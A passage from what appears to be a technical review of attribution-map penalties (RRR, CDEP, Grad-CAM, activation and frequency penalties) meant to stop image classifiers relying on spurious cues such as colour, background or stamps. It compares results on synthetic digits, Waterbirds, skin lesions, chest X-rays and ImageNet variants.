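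Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) achieved the highest score on this version of the task, 64.9%, in *Learning to Look*. They used a vision-language model to locate the digit from the prompt "digit", reduced the result to a thin band along the outline, and trained the network's activation maps to match the band. They trained on this objective alone for the first eleven epochs, then added the classification loss. A red digit has a red outline, so the network could still use colour even if its map follows the outline. The early epochs may have mattered more, because the outline objective alone does little to teach the network the colour code. They did not report separate accuracy figures for the outline and the training schedule, so it is unclear which explains the score.

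### Grey patches in the corners

In the corner-patch task, each training image has a small grey square in one corner whose shade depends on the digit. All three penalties brought accuracy close to that of a network trained on plain digits. Rieger and colleagues attribute this to the patch being separate from every other feature and always in a corner.

The network's structure also helps. Its first fully connected layer has different weights for each position in the feature maps, so training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights for the corners and leaving those for the middle alone, which loses no information about the digit. Training can't do the same for a coloured digit, because every position that carries its colour also carries part of its shape. The size of the patch matters too. CDEP did no better than ordinary training in the version by Heo and colleagues, where a coloured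 block is as large as the digit.

The method also needs few masks on this task. In *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), patches in all four corners cut accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. Further training with feedback on 189 images, about 0.4% of the training set, restored accuracy to within 1.7 points of the original.

High accuracy after training with a penalty doesn't prove that the masks caused it. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, tested this by moving the masks to small rectangles at the top or bottom edge of the image, where they covered neither the patch nor the digit. A penalty that works by making the network ignore the masked area should then have almost no effect. They used digits and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of images showing ten types of clothing. The table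 shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a network trained without a penalty.

| | Digits, correct masks | Digits, misplaced masks | Clothing, correct masks | Clothing, misplaced masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +12.2 |

RRR passes the test, but CDEP gained nearly as much on the digits from masks in the wrong place as from masks on the patches, so most of its success there cannot come from information about the patch. Friedrich and colleagues call its use worrisome for this reason. They don't identify the cause, but the CDEP penalty may restrain the network's weights in general, much as weight decay does. That is less likely to explain the coloured-digit result, because Rieger and colleagues used weight decay in all their digit networks and those trained without an attribution penalty still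 scored 0.2%. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent control for the coloured-digit result, such as penalising single pixels only in the black margin.

CDEP's accuracy was also lower on the clothing images. Accuracy was 89.1% without patches and 58.3% with them. RRR restored it to 89.4%, but CDEP only to 76.7%. In another test, Friedrich and colleagues trained networks normally for 50 epochs, until the networks relied heavily on the patch, and then switched the penalty on. Networks trained with RRR recovered after a sharp drop in accuracy, but those trained with CDEP did not.

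The same study shows how much an attribution map depends on the method that produced it. Friedrich and colleagues measured the share of the patch area that each map highlighted. For the digits, RRR reduced this share from 23% to zero on input-gradient maps, the kind it penalises. On maps from LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in output, the share fell only from 60% to 32%, although the network's accuracy was back to normal. After RRR training, an input-gradient map that highlights none of the patch is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network ignores the patch.

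### Textures behind the digit and on it

*Learning Robust Convolutional Neural Networks with Relevant Feature Focusing via Explanations* (Adachi and Yamaguchi, 2022) uses planted textures instead of colours. Its Textured MNIST dataset fills the digit with one texture and the background with another, both taken from photographs of surfaces with labels such as "striped", "woven" and "cracked". In the hardest setting, each digit class has its own kind of background texture during training, while the digit's texture is random. At test time, both textures are random.

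Their method, relevant feature focusing, penalises Grad-CAM maps. For each image, it computes a map at each of four depths of a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, and scales each map so that its values add up to 1. It then squares the values outside the digit's mask and adds them to the loss, with larger weights for the deeper layers. Because of the scaling, the network has to move a larger share of the map onto the digit to reduce the penalty, and can't do so by shrinking the whole map.

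When each digit class had a fixed background texture in training, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 46.7%, averaged over three runs. This is a clear gain, but still far below the more than 99% that the same network reaches when training backgrounds are random. When the digit's own texture was also fixed by class in training, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.3%. This gain is even weaker evidence that the network uses shape, because it may be using the digit's texture.

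The size of the digit made a large difference. These results are for digits at random positions in an image 224 pixels wide:

| Digit width in pixels | No penalty | Grad-CAM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 56 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| 112 | 18.7 | 22.6 |
| 168 | 25.8 | 36.6 |
| 223 | 28.5 | 46.0 |

Both networks performed at chance on the smallest digits, which were 28 pixels wide. For a 224-pixel image, the deepest Grad-CAM map of a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell spans 32 pixels, more than the whole digit. Also penalising the shallower layers, where the maps are finer, improved accuracy at intermediate sizes but made no difference at 28 pixels. With only the deepest layer penalised, accuracy for digits 168 pixels wide was 32.7%. Adachi and Yamaguchi regard objects as small as 28 pixels as an extreme case that hardly occurs in natural datasets.

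Adachi and Yamaguchi also trained a second network to draw masks from a few examples, so that fewer had to be made by hand. One hand-made mask per digit class, or ten in total, gave 50.3%, compared with 46.4% when every training image had its true mask. Ten per class gave 56.7%, though the runs varied widely. They suggest that the drawn masks are more informative because their soft edges, with values between 0 and 1, can express how much each pixel matters. Alternatively, the exact position of the mask may matter less than the general restraint that the penalty puts on the network. A control with misplaced masks, like the one by Friedrich and colleagues, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

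A texture cue on the object is more relevant to the question of shape against texture than one in the background. Gupta and colleagues built a dataset with such a cue, TextureMNIST, in which the strokes of each digit class have their own texture during training and random textures at test. Ordinary training scored 11.2%, CDEP 10.2%, RRR 11.4% and expected gradients 10.4%, all close to chance. Their own method, with texture samples in place of colour patches, scored 48.8%, or 56.6% with the extra pixel-level penalty.

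The TextureMNIST experiment may be weak evidence about whether a penalty can reduce the use of texture, because the networks may not have learned anything that worked outside the training set. Gupta and colleagues also tested the networks trained on TextureMNIST with three sets of coloured digits, and the ordinary network scored 11.35% on all three and on the random textures. That is exactly the share of 1s among MNIST's test digits, so the network was probably answering "1" every time. A network that followed texture would have given different answers to different textures. CDEP's score was also identical on all four sets, at 10.18%. Pixel penalties appear to fail completely when the texture is on the object, which would fit the earlier argument that a single pixel can't carry texture, but the networks' failure to learn could also explain the result.

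### A penalty or more varied data

Results on Textured MNIST also show that a penalty helps only under special conditions. When Adachi and Yamaguchi gave 20% of the 54,000 training images (about 10,800) a background from a random class, accuracy was 99.4% without the penalty and 99.5% with it. A network that used only the background would misclassify many of these images, raising its training loss, while the shape of the digit always matched the label. Adding images that break the pattern, where that is possible, helped far more than the penalty.

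How many exceptions a network needs depends on how reliable the right cue is. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) used a two-class version of the coloured digits, in which the digits are red or green and the network has to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the images were deliberately given the wrong label, so even a network that identified every shape correctly would score only about 75%. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on test images where the usual link between colour and label is reversed.

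| Training images with the "wrong" colour | Ordinary training | Pal and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| 30% | 66.7 | 70.2 |
| 10% | 27.3 | 71.5 |
| None | 0.0 | 70.3 |

With 10% exceptions, colour matches the label in 90% of the training images and shape in only 75%, so colour is still the better predictor and the network mostly relies on it. With 30% exceptions, colour matches the label in 70% of the images, so shape becomes the better predictor. In Textured MNIST, shape always matched the label, which is probably why a modest number of exceptions was enough.

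Pal and colleagues' method is related to a gradient penalty, but it acts on the few numbers an autoencoder compresses each image into, rather than on pixels. One of these numbers carries mostly colour. During training they add random noise to each number, and add more to those that correlate strongly with the label. They show that when the noise is small, this is close to penalising the classifier's sensitivity to those numbers. Adding equal noise to every number didn't help, and the method also didn't help when the autoencoder failed to separate colour from shape. Its weakness is that it assumes the feature most correlated with the label is the spurious one. That holds here because the mislabelled images make shape less reliable than colour. Where shape is the best predictor, the method would add the most noise to shape.

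Designers can also create the exceptions themselves by adding copies of the training images with random values in place of the patch. When Friedrich and colleagues tested this method, it reached 98.9% on the digits and 87.7% on the clothing, about as good as RRR's 98.8% and 89.4%. But RRR needed only a few dozen masks, considerably fewer than this method.

In the broadest comparison of the two approaches, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed items from Fashion-MNIST on small photographs and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The cue matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer. Two of their methods act on input gradients. One penalises attributions outside the object, and the other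 matches the attribution map to the object's mask. A third method uses the mask to make an extra copy of each image with the background blanked out, and trains the network to classify that copy too.

Training on object-only copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average when the cue no longer matched the label. The attribution methods added at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points. Dembinsky and colleagues also showed the networks the object alone and the cue alone, and found that training on object-only copies gave the most reliable shift towards the object, mainly for patches and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label. It helped less with the colour cast, since a tinted object keeps its tint when the background is removed. The attribution methods were more competitive there, but their gains were still small.

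These gains are much smaller than the 20 or 30 points that RRR achieved on corner patches. The averages include settings with weak cues, where there was little to correct in the ordinary network. The attribution penalties may also have been too weak. Dembinsky and colleagues set λ no higher than 1, and found that the loss for attributions outside the object was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss. They report that the maps had stopped improving within this range, but a stronger penalty could still have affected accuracy. However, they chose λ for each method by its accuracy on the test images with random cues, which inflates the results of all the methods. The study is therefore stronger evidence that improved maps don't guarantee improved behaviour than that attribution penalties can never produce larger gains.

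### From planted cues to photographs

Experimenters can use planted cues to detect a penalty that fails, or one that succeeds for the wrong reason, as CDEP did with misplaced masks. Planted cues can also show that success is possible, as RRR's results on corner patches convincingly do. Both uses require knowing the cue in advance and controlling how often it appears, which often isn't possible with photographs.

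A plain digit also has little besides its shape for a network to use. If a penalty weakens the use of colour, any remaining accuracy has to come from the strokes, so the network then relies more on shape. CDEP's 31.0% on coloured digits is therefore evidence that a penalty can reduce the use of colour, but it doesn't predict the penalty's effect on photographs, where a network can use either fur or outline. The TextureMNIST experiment comes closest to testing whether a network uses texture or shape, but its results can't count for or against CDEP without baselines that have clearly learned to use the texture.

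## Trials on photographs and medical images with background penalties

Most attribution penalties for photographs and medical scans target the background, because a mask can separate it from the object. Such a penalty can help only if the classifier uses the background. Classifiers clearly do so on Waterbirds-100, a synthetic dataset of birds against scenes of land or water. In the training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, but in the test images each kind appears equally often on both. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on this dataset. The network correctly classified only 43.4% of the waterbirds on land, below the 50% expected from guessing.

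Waterbirds-100 is an extreme case, because nothing in its training images discourages a classifier from using the background. The evidence from ordinary photographs is less exact. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) gives examples of vision transformers that labelled a lemon on grass as a golf ball, a bus in snow as a snowplough and a porcupine near the ocean as a sea lion. The attribution maps for these images highlight the surroundings. The examples show that such errors happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them.

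Medical datasets can have stronger background cues than photographs. Researchers often have to take scans of sick patients from one hospital and scans of healthy people from another. The peculiarities of each source then become a background cue for the class, as *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, cite researchers who could accurately tell which dataset a chest X-ray came from after removing the lungs from the image.

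### CDEP and the coloured patches in skin photographs

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, 19,372 benign and 2,282 cancerous. A coloured patch appears near about half of the benign lesions and none of the cancerous ones.

To make the masks, they divided each photograph into regions of similar colour with a standard program called SLIC, then marked the regions whose average colour differed substantially from what they call typical Caucasian skin tone. This saved them from drawing thousands of masks by hand, but the rule depends on the patient having light skin. On darker skin it could mark the skin itself as irrelevant, and perhaps the lesion too.

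The table shows their results, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of predicted cancers that are real with the share of real cancers that the network finds. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Training | F1, images without patches | F1, all images | AUC, images without patches | AUC, all images |
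|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| No penalty, patched images left out | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| RRR | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP has the best score in every column, but its F1 is only 0.02 higher than that of a model trained without the patched images, and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.012. Leaving those images out also discards roughly 45% of the data, so CDEP's small advantage could come from having more benign lesions to learn from.

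Neither test set directly measures how much the network relies on patches. A network that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion can't be misled by images without patches, and in the full test set patches still appear only with benign lesions. A direct test would need images of cancers with patches beside them. The gain on patch-free images is better evidence that the penalised network learned more about the lesions themselves than that it relied less on patches. Grad-CAM maps showed less heat on the patches after training with CDEP, which is some evidence of reduced reliance because CDEP penalises a different kind of attribution. Rieger and colleagues also noticed, anecdotally, that patches received less heat when their colour was far from light skin tones.

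They conclude from RRR's poor scores that penalising gradients makes it harder to learn relevant features. But the comparison was uneven, because RRR needed so much memory that they had to use batches of 16 images and a very low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings. Heo and colleagues later used a smaller network and found that RRR and CDEP had much the same effect on these photographs, and that both lowered accuracy on cancers.

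### Fine-tuning vision transformers on 1,500 photographs

The largest gains on photographs that nobody had altered come from Chefer and colleagues, who fine-tuned vision transformers that were already good at ImageNet. Their penalty uses an attribution method made for transformers. At each layer, a transformer computes attention weights, which set how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch. The method multiplies each weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative results to zero, and averages over the layer's parallel sets of weights. This gives a matrix Ā for each layer. A running matrix R starts with each patch relevant only to itself, and every layer updates it:

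R ← R + ĀR

The update counts indirect influence. Suppose a cow patch draws on a grass patch with a weight of 0.5 in the first layer, and the class token, which the network uses to produce the final label, draws on the cow patch with a weight of 0.4 in the second. The cow patch then gets a relevance of 0.4 and the grass patch gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, even though the class token never drew on the grass patch directly.

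The training loss has three parts:

loss = 0.8 × (2B + 0.3F) + 0.2C

B is the average squared relevance of the background, which training pushes towards 0. F measures how far the relevance of the object's pixels falls short of 1, the maximum. Chefer and colleagues gave F a low weight because a classifier should be able to concentrate on particular features of an object. C is a cross-entropy loss that uses the model's own predicted label as its target, to keep the predictions from drifting. Without C, the ImageNet accuracy of one model, ViT-B, fell from 81.5% to 77.8%.

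Fine-tuning used only three photographs from each of 500 classes, or 1,500 in all. The masks came from either human annotators or a program that finds objects without labels. The table shows the average change in accuracy for seven models, in percentage points.

| Test set | Hand-made masks | Automatic masks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-A | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet | +5.0 | +5.0 |
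| ImageNet-R | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The gains on the shifted test sets were about as large for the 500 classes left out of fine-tuning, so the models learned something more general than where to find particular kinds of object. The effect varied a lot between classes, and Chefer and colleagues suggest that some classes depend more on context than others. They also fine-tuned the models with RRR. On ViT-B, RRR added 2.9 points on ImageNet-A and 3.0 on ObjectNet, compared with 8.1 and 7.1 for their own method, but RRR did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet. They found RRR hard to tune on transformers, whose input gradients are less stable than those of convolutional networks.

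Fine-tuning produced the smallest improvement on sketches, which have no colour and little natural texture and so should clearly show any improvement that comes from relying more on shape. Chefer and colleagues attribute this result to drawings often having a plain background or none, which gives a background penalty little to correct. That is plausible, but it also means that the larger gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet probably come from ignoring backgrounds and are weak evidence of greater reliance on shape.

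Results for ViT-B with parts of the loss removed are consistent with this. Its accuracy on sketches was 35.4% before fine-tuning and 36.2% after. Without the object term F it was 35.2%, and without the background term B it was 36.4%, so the background penalty did not improve accuracy on sketches. DeiT-B, the other model tested this way, got slightly worse at sketches with the full loss, falling from 31.2% to 30.9%. The object term could encourage the use of shape, since it rewards a model for using more of the object, but a model can also satisfy it by using texture across the whole object, such as an elephant's hide.

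### Boxes in place of masks

Drawing an exact mask of an object takes much longer than drawing a rectangle around it, so Rao and colleagues tested whether rectangles, known as bounding boxes, are good enough. They compared several penalties and attribution methods on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, in which one picture can contain several labelled objects.

The researchers' own penalty, the energy loss, rewards a network for the share of its positive attribution that falls inside the box. If the pixels in the box have attributions of 2 and 1 and a pixel outside has 3, the share is 3/6 = 0.5. The older L1 loss pushes every attribution inside the box towards 1 and every attribution outside towards 0. Because a box around a cow also contains some grass, the L1 loss pushes the network to use that grass. The energy loss doesn't push it to use the grass, since the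 attribution can fall anywhere in the box. The energy loss still worked when the researchers made the boxes up to 50% larger, while the L1 loss gave steadily worse results.

Boxes on only 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs) were enough to raise the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. When the test images came from the same source as the training images, accuracy usually fell as focus on the object rose. Rao and colleagues explain that the background is still a good clue in these images, and the penalty discourages the network from using it.

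Waterbirds-100 removes that clue. The next table gives accuracy in per cent with boxes on 1% of the training images. It also includes results from a reproduction by Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024), which has the same title as the original, *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. The original figures are averages of four runs, while the reproduction's figures come from single runs.

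| Training | Waterbirds on land, original | Waterbirds on land, reproduction | All test images, original | All test images, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.4 | 40.5 | 68.7 | 65.4 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 | 55.0 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| L1 loss | 51.1 | 52.1 | 69.5 | 70.1 |

The results agree well, especially since Sauter and colleagues had to write their own code for this experiment. Even after a gain of 13 to 15 points, the network still misclassifies nearly half of the waterbirds on land.

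Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, training the network to tell land from water and penalising attributions inside the box around the bird. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. The energy loss can therefore steer a network towards either the bird or the background, which would be harder to explain if the loss were only a general regulariser. Training with misplaced boxes, as Friedrich and colleagues did with misplaced masks on digits, would test this more strictly.

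Sauter and colleagues found a problem with measuring success by the share of attribution inside the box: a large box contains more attribution than a small one, whichever parts of the image the network uses. The correlation between box size and score was 0.82. On 100 COCO photographs, the boxes contained 35% of a guided network's attribution on average, but only 16% of the attribution was on the object itself.

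They also question whether ignoring the background is always desirable. They showed people six objects cut out of their surroundings, asked what each one was, and then showed the whole photograph. People changed their answers 99 times, and 80% of those changes corrected a mistake. The result shows that a background can supply evidence that the object lacks, but not how often context is necessary, because the researchers chose images in which it seemed to be.

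### Penalising activations, and tracing relevance backwards

A network can have small gradients at a distracting pixel and still respond to it in deeper layers. Zhang, Williams and Toni found this in X-ray classifiers trained with RRR, and in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* they proposed penalising the responses instead. At several depths of a convolutional network, their method adds up the feature maps, shrinks the mask to the same size, and penalises all activity in the masked area. If a ReLU unit stays at zero there, small changes to the pixels beneath it have no effect on its output, so the gradient through it is also zero.

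One test of the activation penalty used 5,232 chest X-rays of children, with "ABC" stamped on the healthy ones and "XYZ" on those with pneumonia. When the stamps were swapped in the test images, an ordinary network's score fell sharply. With the penalty, three different architectures kept their scores and nearly matched networks trained on clean X-rays. RRR failed on one of the three, DenseNet-121. Networks trained with RRR also depended on the stamps in a test on knee X-rays, where the stamps indicated five grades of arthritis.

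The activation penalty also adds little computation because it needs no gradient of a gradient. A ResNet-18 processed 38.5 batches per second without a penalty, 36.7 with the activation penalty and 12.5 with RRR.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the masks with random ones. Two of the three architectures then went back to using the stamps on the chest X-rays, so the location of the penalty matters. Masks derived from a second network worked much better than random ones on these X-rays, even when that network had trained on a clean set only 1% as large as the stamped set. Such masks were less reliable on the knee images.

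An activation penalty works for a stamp in the corner of an image, where nothing is relevant to the classification, but not for fur, because fur produces activity in the same places as the cat's outline.

Bassi and colleagues use a different attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score backwards through the network. In its basic form, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The penalty applies to both positive and negative relevance in the background, whereas a Grad-CAM penalty misses the negative part.

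In their first trials, they added a circle, square or triangle to the background of each training image, with one shape for each class. The table shows average F1 on photographs of three dog breeds. The test images had the same shapes, no shapes, or shapes assigned to the wrong breed.

| Training | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
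| RRR | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Background erased before classification | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Relevance penalty | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

An ordinary network that had never seen the planted shapes scored 0.56, so the relevance penalty removed essentially all of the damage. The same was true for photographs of faces, where the penalised network scored 0.81 on all three tests. On chest X-rays it scored 0.78 on all three, while an ordinary network trained without planted shapes scored 0.55. The penalised network probably did better because these X-rays came from different hospitals and had real background cues as well. Bassi and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed all the networks they compared it with on X-rays from outside sources.

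Besides the relevance penalty, erasing the background first was the only approach that planted shapes never affected. It uses one network to find the object and a second to classify what remains, so it is slower in use, whereas the relevance penalty needs masks only during training. It also scored lower on the X-rays, at 0.62. For a designer who can run two networks, erasing the background is still simpler and ensures that the classifier has no access to it.

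The choice of attribution method made a large difference. When Bassi and colleagues computed attributions by multiplying each pixel by its gradient and kept the rest of the training the same, the results on dogs hardly changed. On the chest X-rays, the score was only 0.54, and it fell to 0.42 when the shapes were misleading.

### Whether better maps go with better generalisation

Chefer and colleagues improved both the attribution maps of their models and their accuracy on unfamiliar images, which makes it tempting to judge a classifier by its map. Viviano and colleagues started with the same assumption and set out to test it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on images with masks in five ways, besides ordinary training:

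- RRR.
- GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.
- ActDiff, which runs each image through the network twice, once with the background pixels shuffled, and penalises the distance between the two sets of activations near the output.
- An adversarial method, in which a second network tries to tell from those activations whether the background was shuffled, and the classifier learns to prevent this.
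- Training only on images with shuffled backgrounds, with no penalty.

Each map was scored by selecting its strongest pixels, as many as the mask contained, and dividing the area where they overlapped the mask by the total area the two covered, so a score of 1 means that they coincide. The test was repeated with input gradients, integrated gradients, and a method that blanks out one small square at a time and records the change in output.

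In the first task, which was synthetic, the network had to tell images with one cross from images with two, and a small box in a bottom corner revealed the answer. The box switched corners in the test images. The ordinary network's AUC was 0, meaning it ranked every pair of test images the wrong way round. Networks trained with ActDiff, the adversarial method or shuffled backgrounds learned to count crosses. RRR and GradMask kept the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. Across the runs, networks with better maps generalised better, as the researchers had expected, except that those trained on shuffled backgrounds generalised well although their maps still highlighted the box.

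The results were different on two tasks with real chest X-rays. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from the first collection, and in the test images 90% came from the second. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the collections differed visibly. In the second task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the cue was whether the X-ray beam had entered from the patient's front or back. The cue's link with the disease was again reversed for the test. The masks were boxes that doctors had drawn around signs of pneumonia. The table gives averages over ten runs, with map scores for input gradients.

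| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, map score | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled backgrounds only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its maps got worse. Map scores also fell under the other two attribution methods, from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.08 to 0.04. (One passage of the paper describes a slight improvement, but its table and conclusions report a decline.) GradMask had the best maps but classified no better than chance. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both maps and accuracy, but the most accurate networks were trained on shuffled backgrounds, and their maps were slightly worse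 than those of ordinarily trained networks.

The direction of the beam changes how the whole chest looks, including the lungs, which may explain the GradMask result. A network can rely on the right area and still use the wrong cue within it. Viviano and colleagues mention cues inside the mask as a limitation of all these methods.

The penalty may not have caused ActDiff's success. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues repeated the search for good settings and allowed much weaker penalties. The search selected a λ of about 10⁻¹², which is practically no penalty, and the AUC was 0.71, higher than before. The ActDiff networks also trained with a far lower learning rate than the ordinary network (0.00002 in the second search, against 0.01), which may account for part of the difference between them.

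The researchers also chose settings and stopping points using validation images in which the cue was already reversed. When the validation images instead had the same cue as the training images, every method scored below chance on pneumonia, with AUCs from 0.33 (ActDiff) to 0.43. Ordinary training scored 0.37. On the heart task, some methods still helped. Shuffled backgrounds reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, against 0.64 for ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a penalty's strength using images from a different source, which can be done without knowing the cue in advance.

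The maps did not show where ActDiff's accuracy came from, so they still cannot be relied on to test the classifier. The results also weaken the claim that such penalties improve generalisation on real scans. When the training images had no misleading link between view and disease, no method beat ordinary training on pneumonia, and ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

Viviano and colleagues used small medical datasets with large artificial shifts, and they caution that the link between attribution maps and generalisation may be stronger in other settings. The Waterbirds-100 results suggest that the link can be stronger, at least when the misleading cue lies entirely outside the box.

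### Balancing shape and texture directly

In their main comparisons, Chefer, Rao, Viviano and their colleagues measured accuracy and attribution maps but not shape bias. Measuring it would require conflict images with the background texture erased, because ignoring the background can raise shape bias by itself.

*Teaching CNNs to Mimic Human Visual Cognitive Process & Regularise Texture-Shape Bias* (2020) describes a method that directly targets the balance between shape and texture, and tests it on images where the two conflict. The researchers used product photographs on white backgrounds and made four versions of each: a silhouette, a sample of the texture, a greyscale copy and a drawing of the edges. A separate part of the network processes each version. The network first learns to reconstruct the original photograph from all four versions, then to classify it. In both tasks, attention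 weights determine how much each version counts.

The penalty compares the two sets of weights. If r_i is the share of attention that version i receives in reconstruction and t_i is its share in classification, the penalty is

Σ_i (t_i − r_i)²

The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how much shape should matter. The silhouette received 23.7% of the attention in reconstruction but 21.0% in classification, and the penalty raised the classification figure to 24.0%. It is less clear why the best balance for reconstructing an image should also be the best for classifying it. The researchers point out that silhouettes are nearly useless for telling an apple from an orange.

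For the conflict test, they laid the texture of one product over the shape of another. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Ordinary images | Conflict images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 58.3 | 14.5 |
| Four versions as extra input channels | 62.5 | 11.1 |
| Four separate parts, no penalty | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| Four separate parts, with penalty | 61.8 | 56.9 |

Most of the improvement came from processing the four versions separately, which gained 37.5 points. The penalty added another 4.9. Supplying the same information as extra channels of a standard network gave the best accuracy on ordinary images and the worst on conflict images, so access to a silhouette didn't by itself make the network use it. The method also needs a clean silhouette. The researchers got theirs by using brightness and colour to separate each product from a plain white background, which would not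 work for photographs with natural backgrounds, such as a cow in a field.

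## Experiments that penalise high-frequency attributions

Spatial frequency might separate a cow's outline from the texture of its hide, which a background mask can't do. Blurring removes fine detail such as hair and grain but preserves an animal's overall shape. Several research groups have therefore penalised attribution maps that change rapidly from pixel to pixel. These penalties need no masks and apply to the object as well as its surroundings, so they could in principle reduce a network's use of texture on the object itself.

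### The frequencies of an attribution map

An attribution map is a grid of numbers, so it has spatial frequencies of its own, which can differ from those of the image. Take a row of four pixels and two possible scores:

A = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄

B = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄

The input gradients of A and B are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) for every image. The Fourier transform writes such a row as a sum of waves, and the magnitude of each wave is how much of it the row contains. A's gradient contains only the lowest-frequency wave, which is constant, and B's contains only the highest, which changes sign at every pixel. Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 raises A by 0.4 and leaves B unchanged, while adding the pattern (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) raises B by 0.4 and leaves A unchanged.

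*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves that the Fourier transform of the input gradient is the gradient with respect to the image's frequency components. Strong high frequencies in a gradient map therefore mean that slight changes in fine detail would alter the output.

A gradient predicts how an image change will affect the classifier's output, but it is exact only for very slight changes. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that gradients predicted the effect of changes to an image about as well with their high frequencies filtered out. They traced much of the high-frequency content to max-pooling, which leaves a checkerboard pattern because it passes the gradient back only to the position with the highest value in each small region. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern. Some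 of what a frequency penalty removes may therefore come from the network's architecture rather than from a learned use of textures such as fur.

### Jacobian frequency regularization

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, proposed Jacobian frequency regularization, or JaFR. (Jacobian is another name for the input gradient.) At each training step, the computer finds the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to every pixel, applies the Fourier transform to each colour channel and averages the magnitudes over the channels. It then calculates a score that is high when low frequencies dominate. For one row of magnitudes, from M₁ at the lowest frequency to M_l at the highest, the score is

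M₁^α₁ × M₂^α₂ × … × M_l^α_l

where the exponents α fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. With three magnitudes the exponents are 1, 0 and −1, so (8, 4, 2) scores 8 × 1 × ½ = 4. Halving the highest-frequency magnitude gives (8, 4, 1), which scores 8. Doubling every magnitude changes nothing, because the exponents add up to zero: (16, 8, 4) scores 16/4 = 4 again.

For a whole image, the scores of all the rows and columns add up to a single number B, and the training loss is

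cross-entropy − λ log B

The minus sign rewards a high score. Training needs a gradient of a gradient, as in RRR.

A network can't reduce the JaFR penalty by shrinking all its gradients equally. Halving every gradient, for example, would leave it unchanged but would cut to a quarter the older penalty studied in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019), which sums the squared gradients of all the class scores. JaFR therefore tests the effect of frequency more specifically, although changing the balance of frequencies can still have other effects on training.

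### Accuracy on corrupted images

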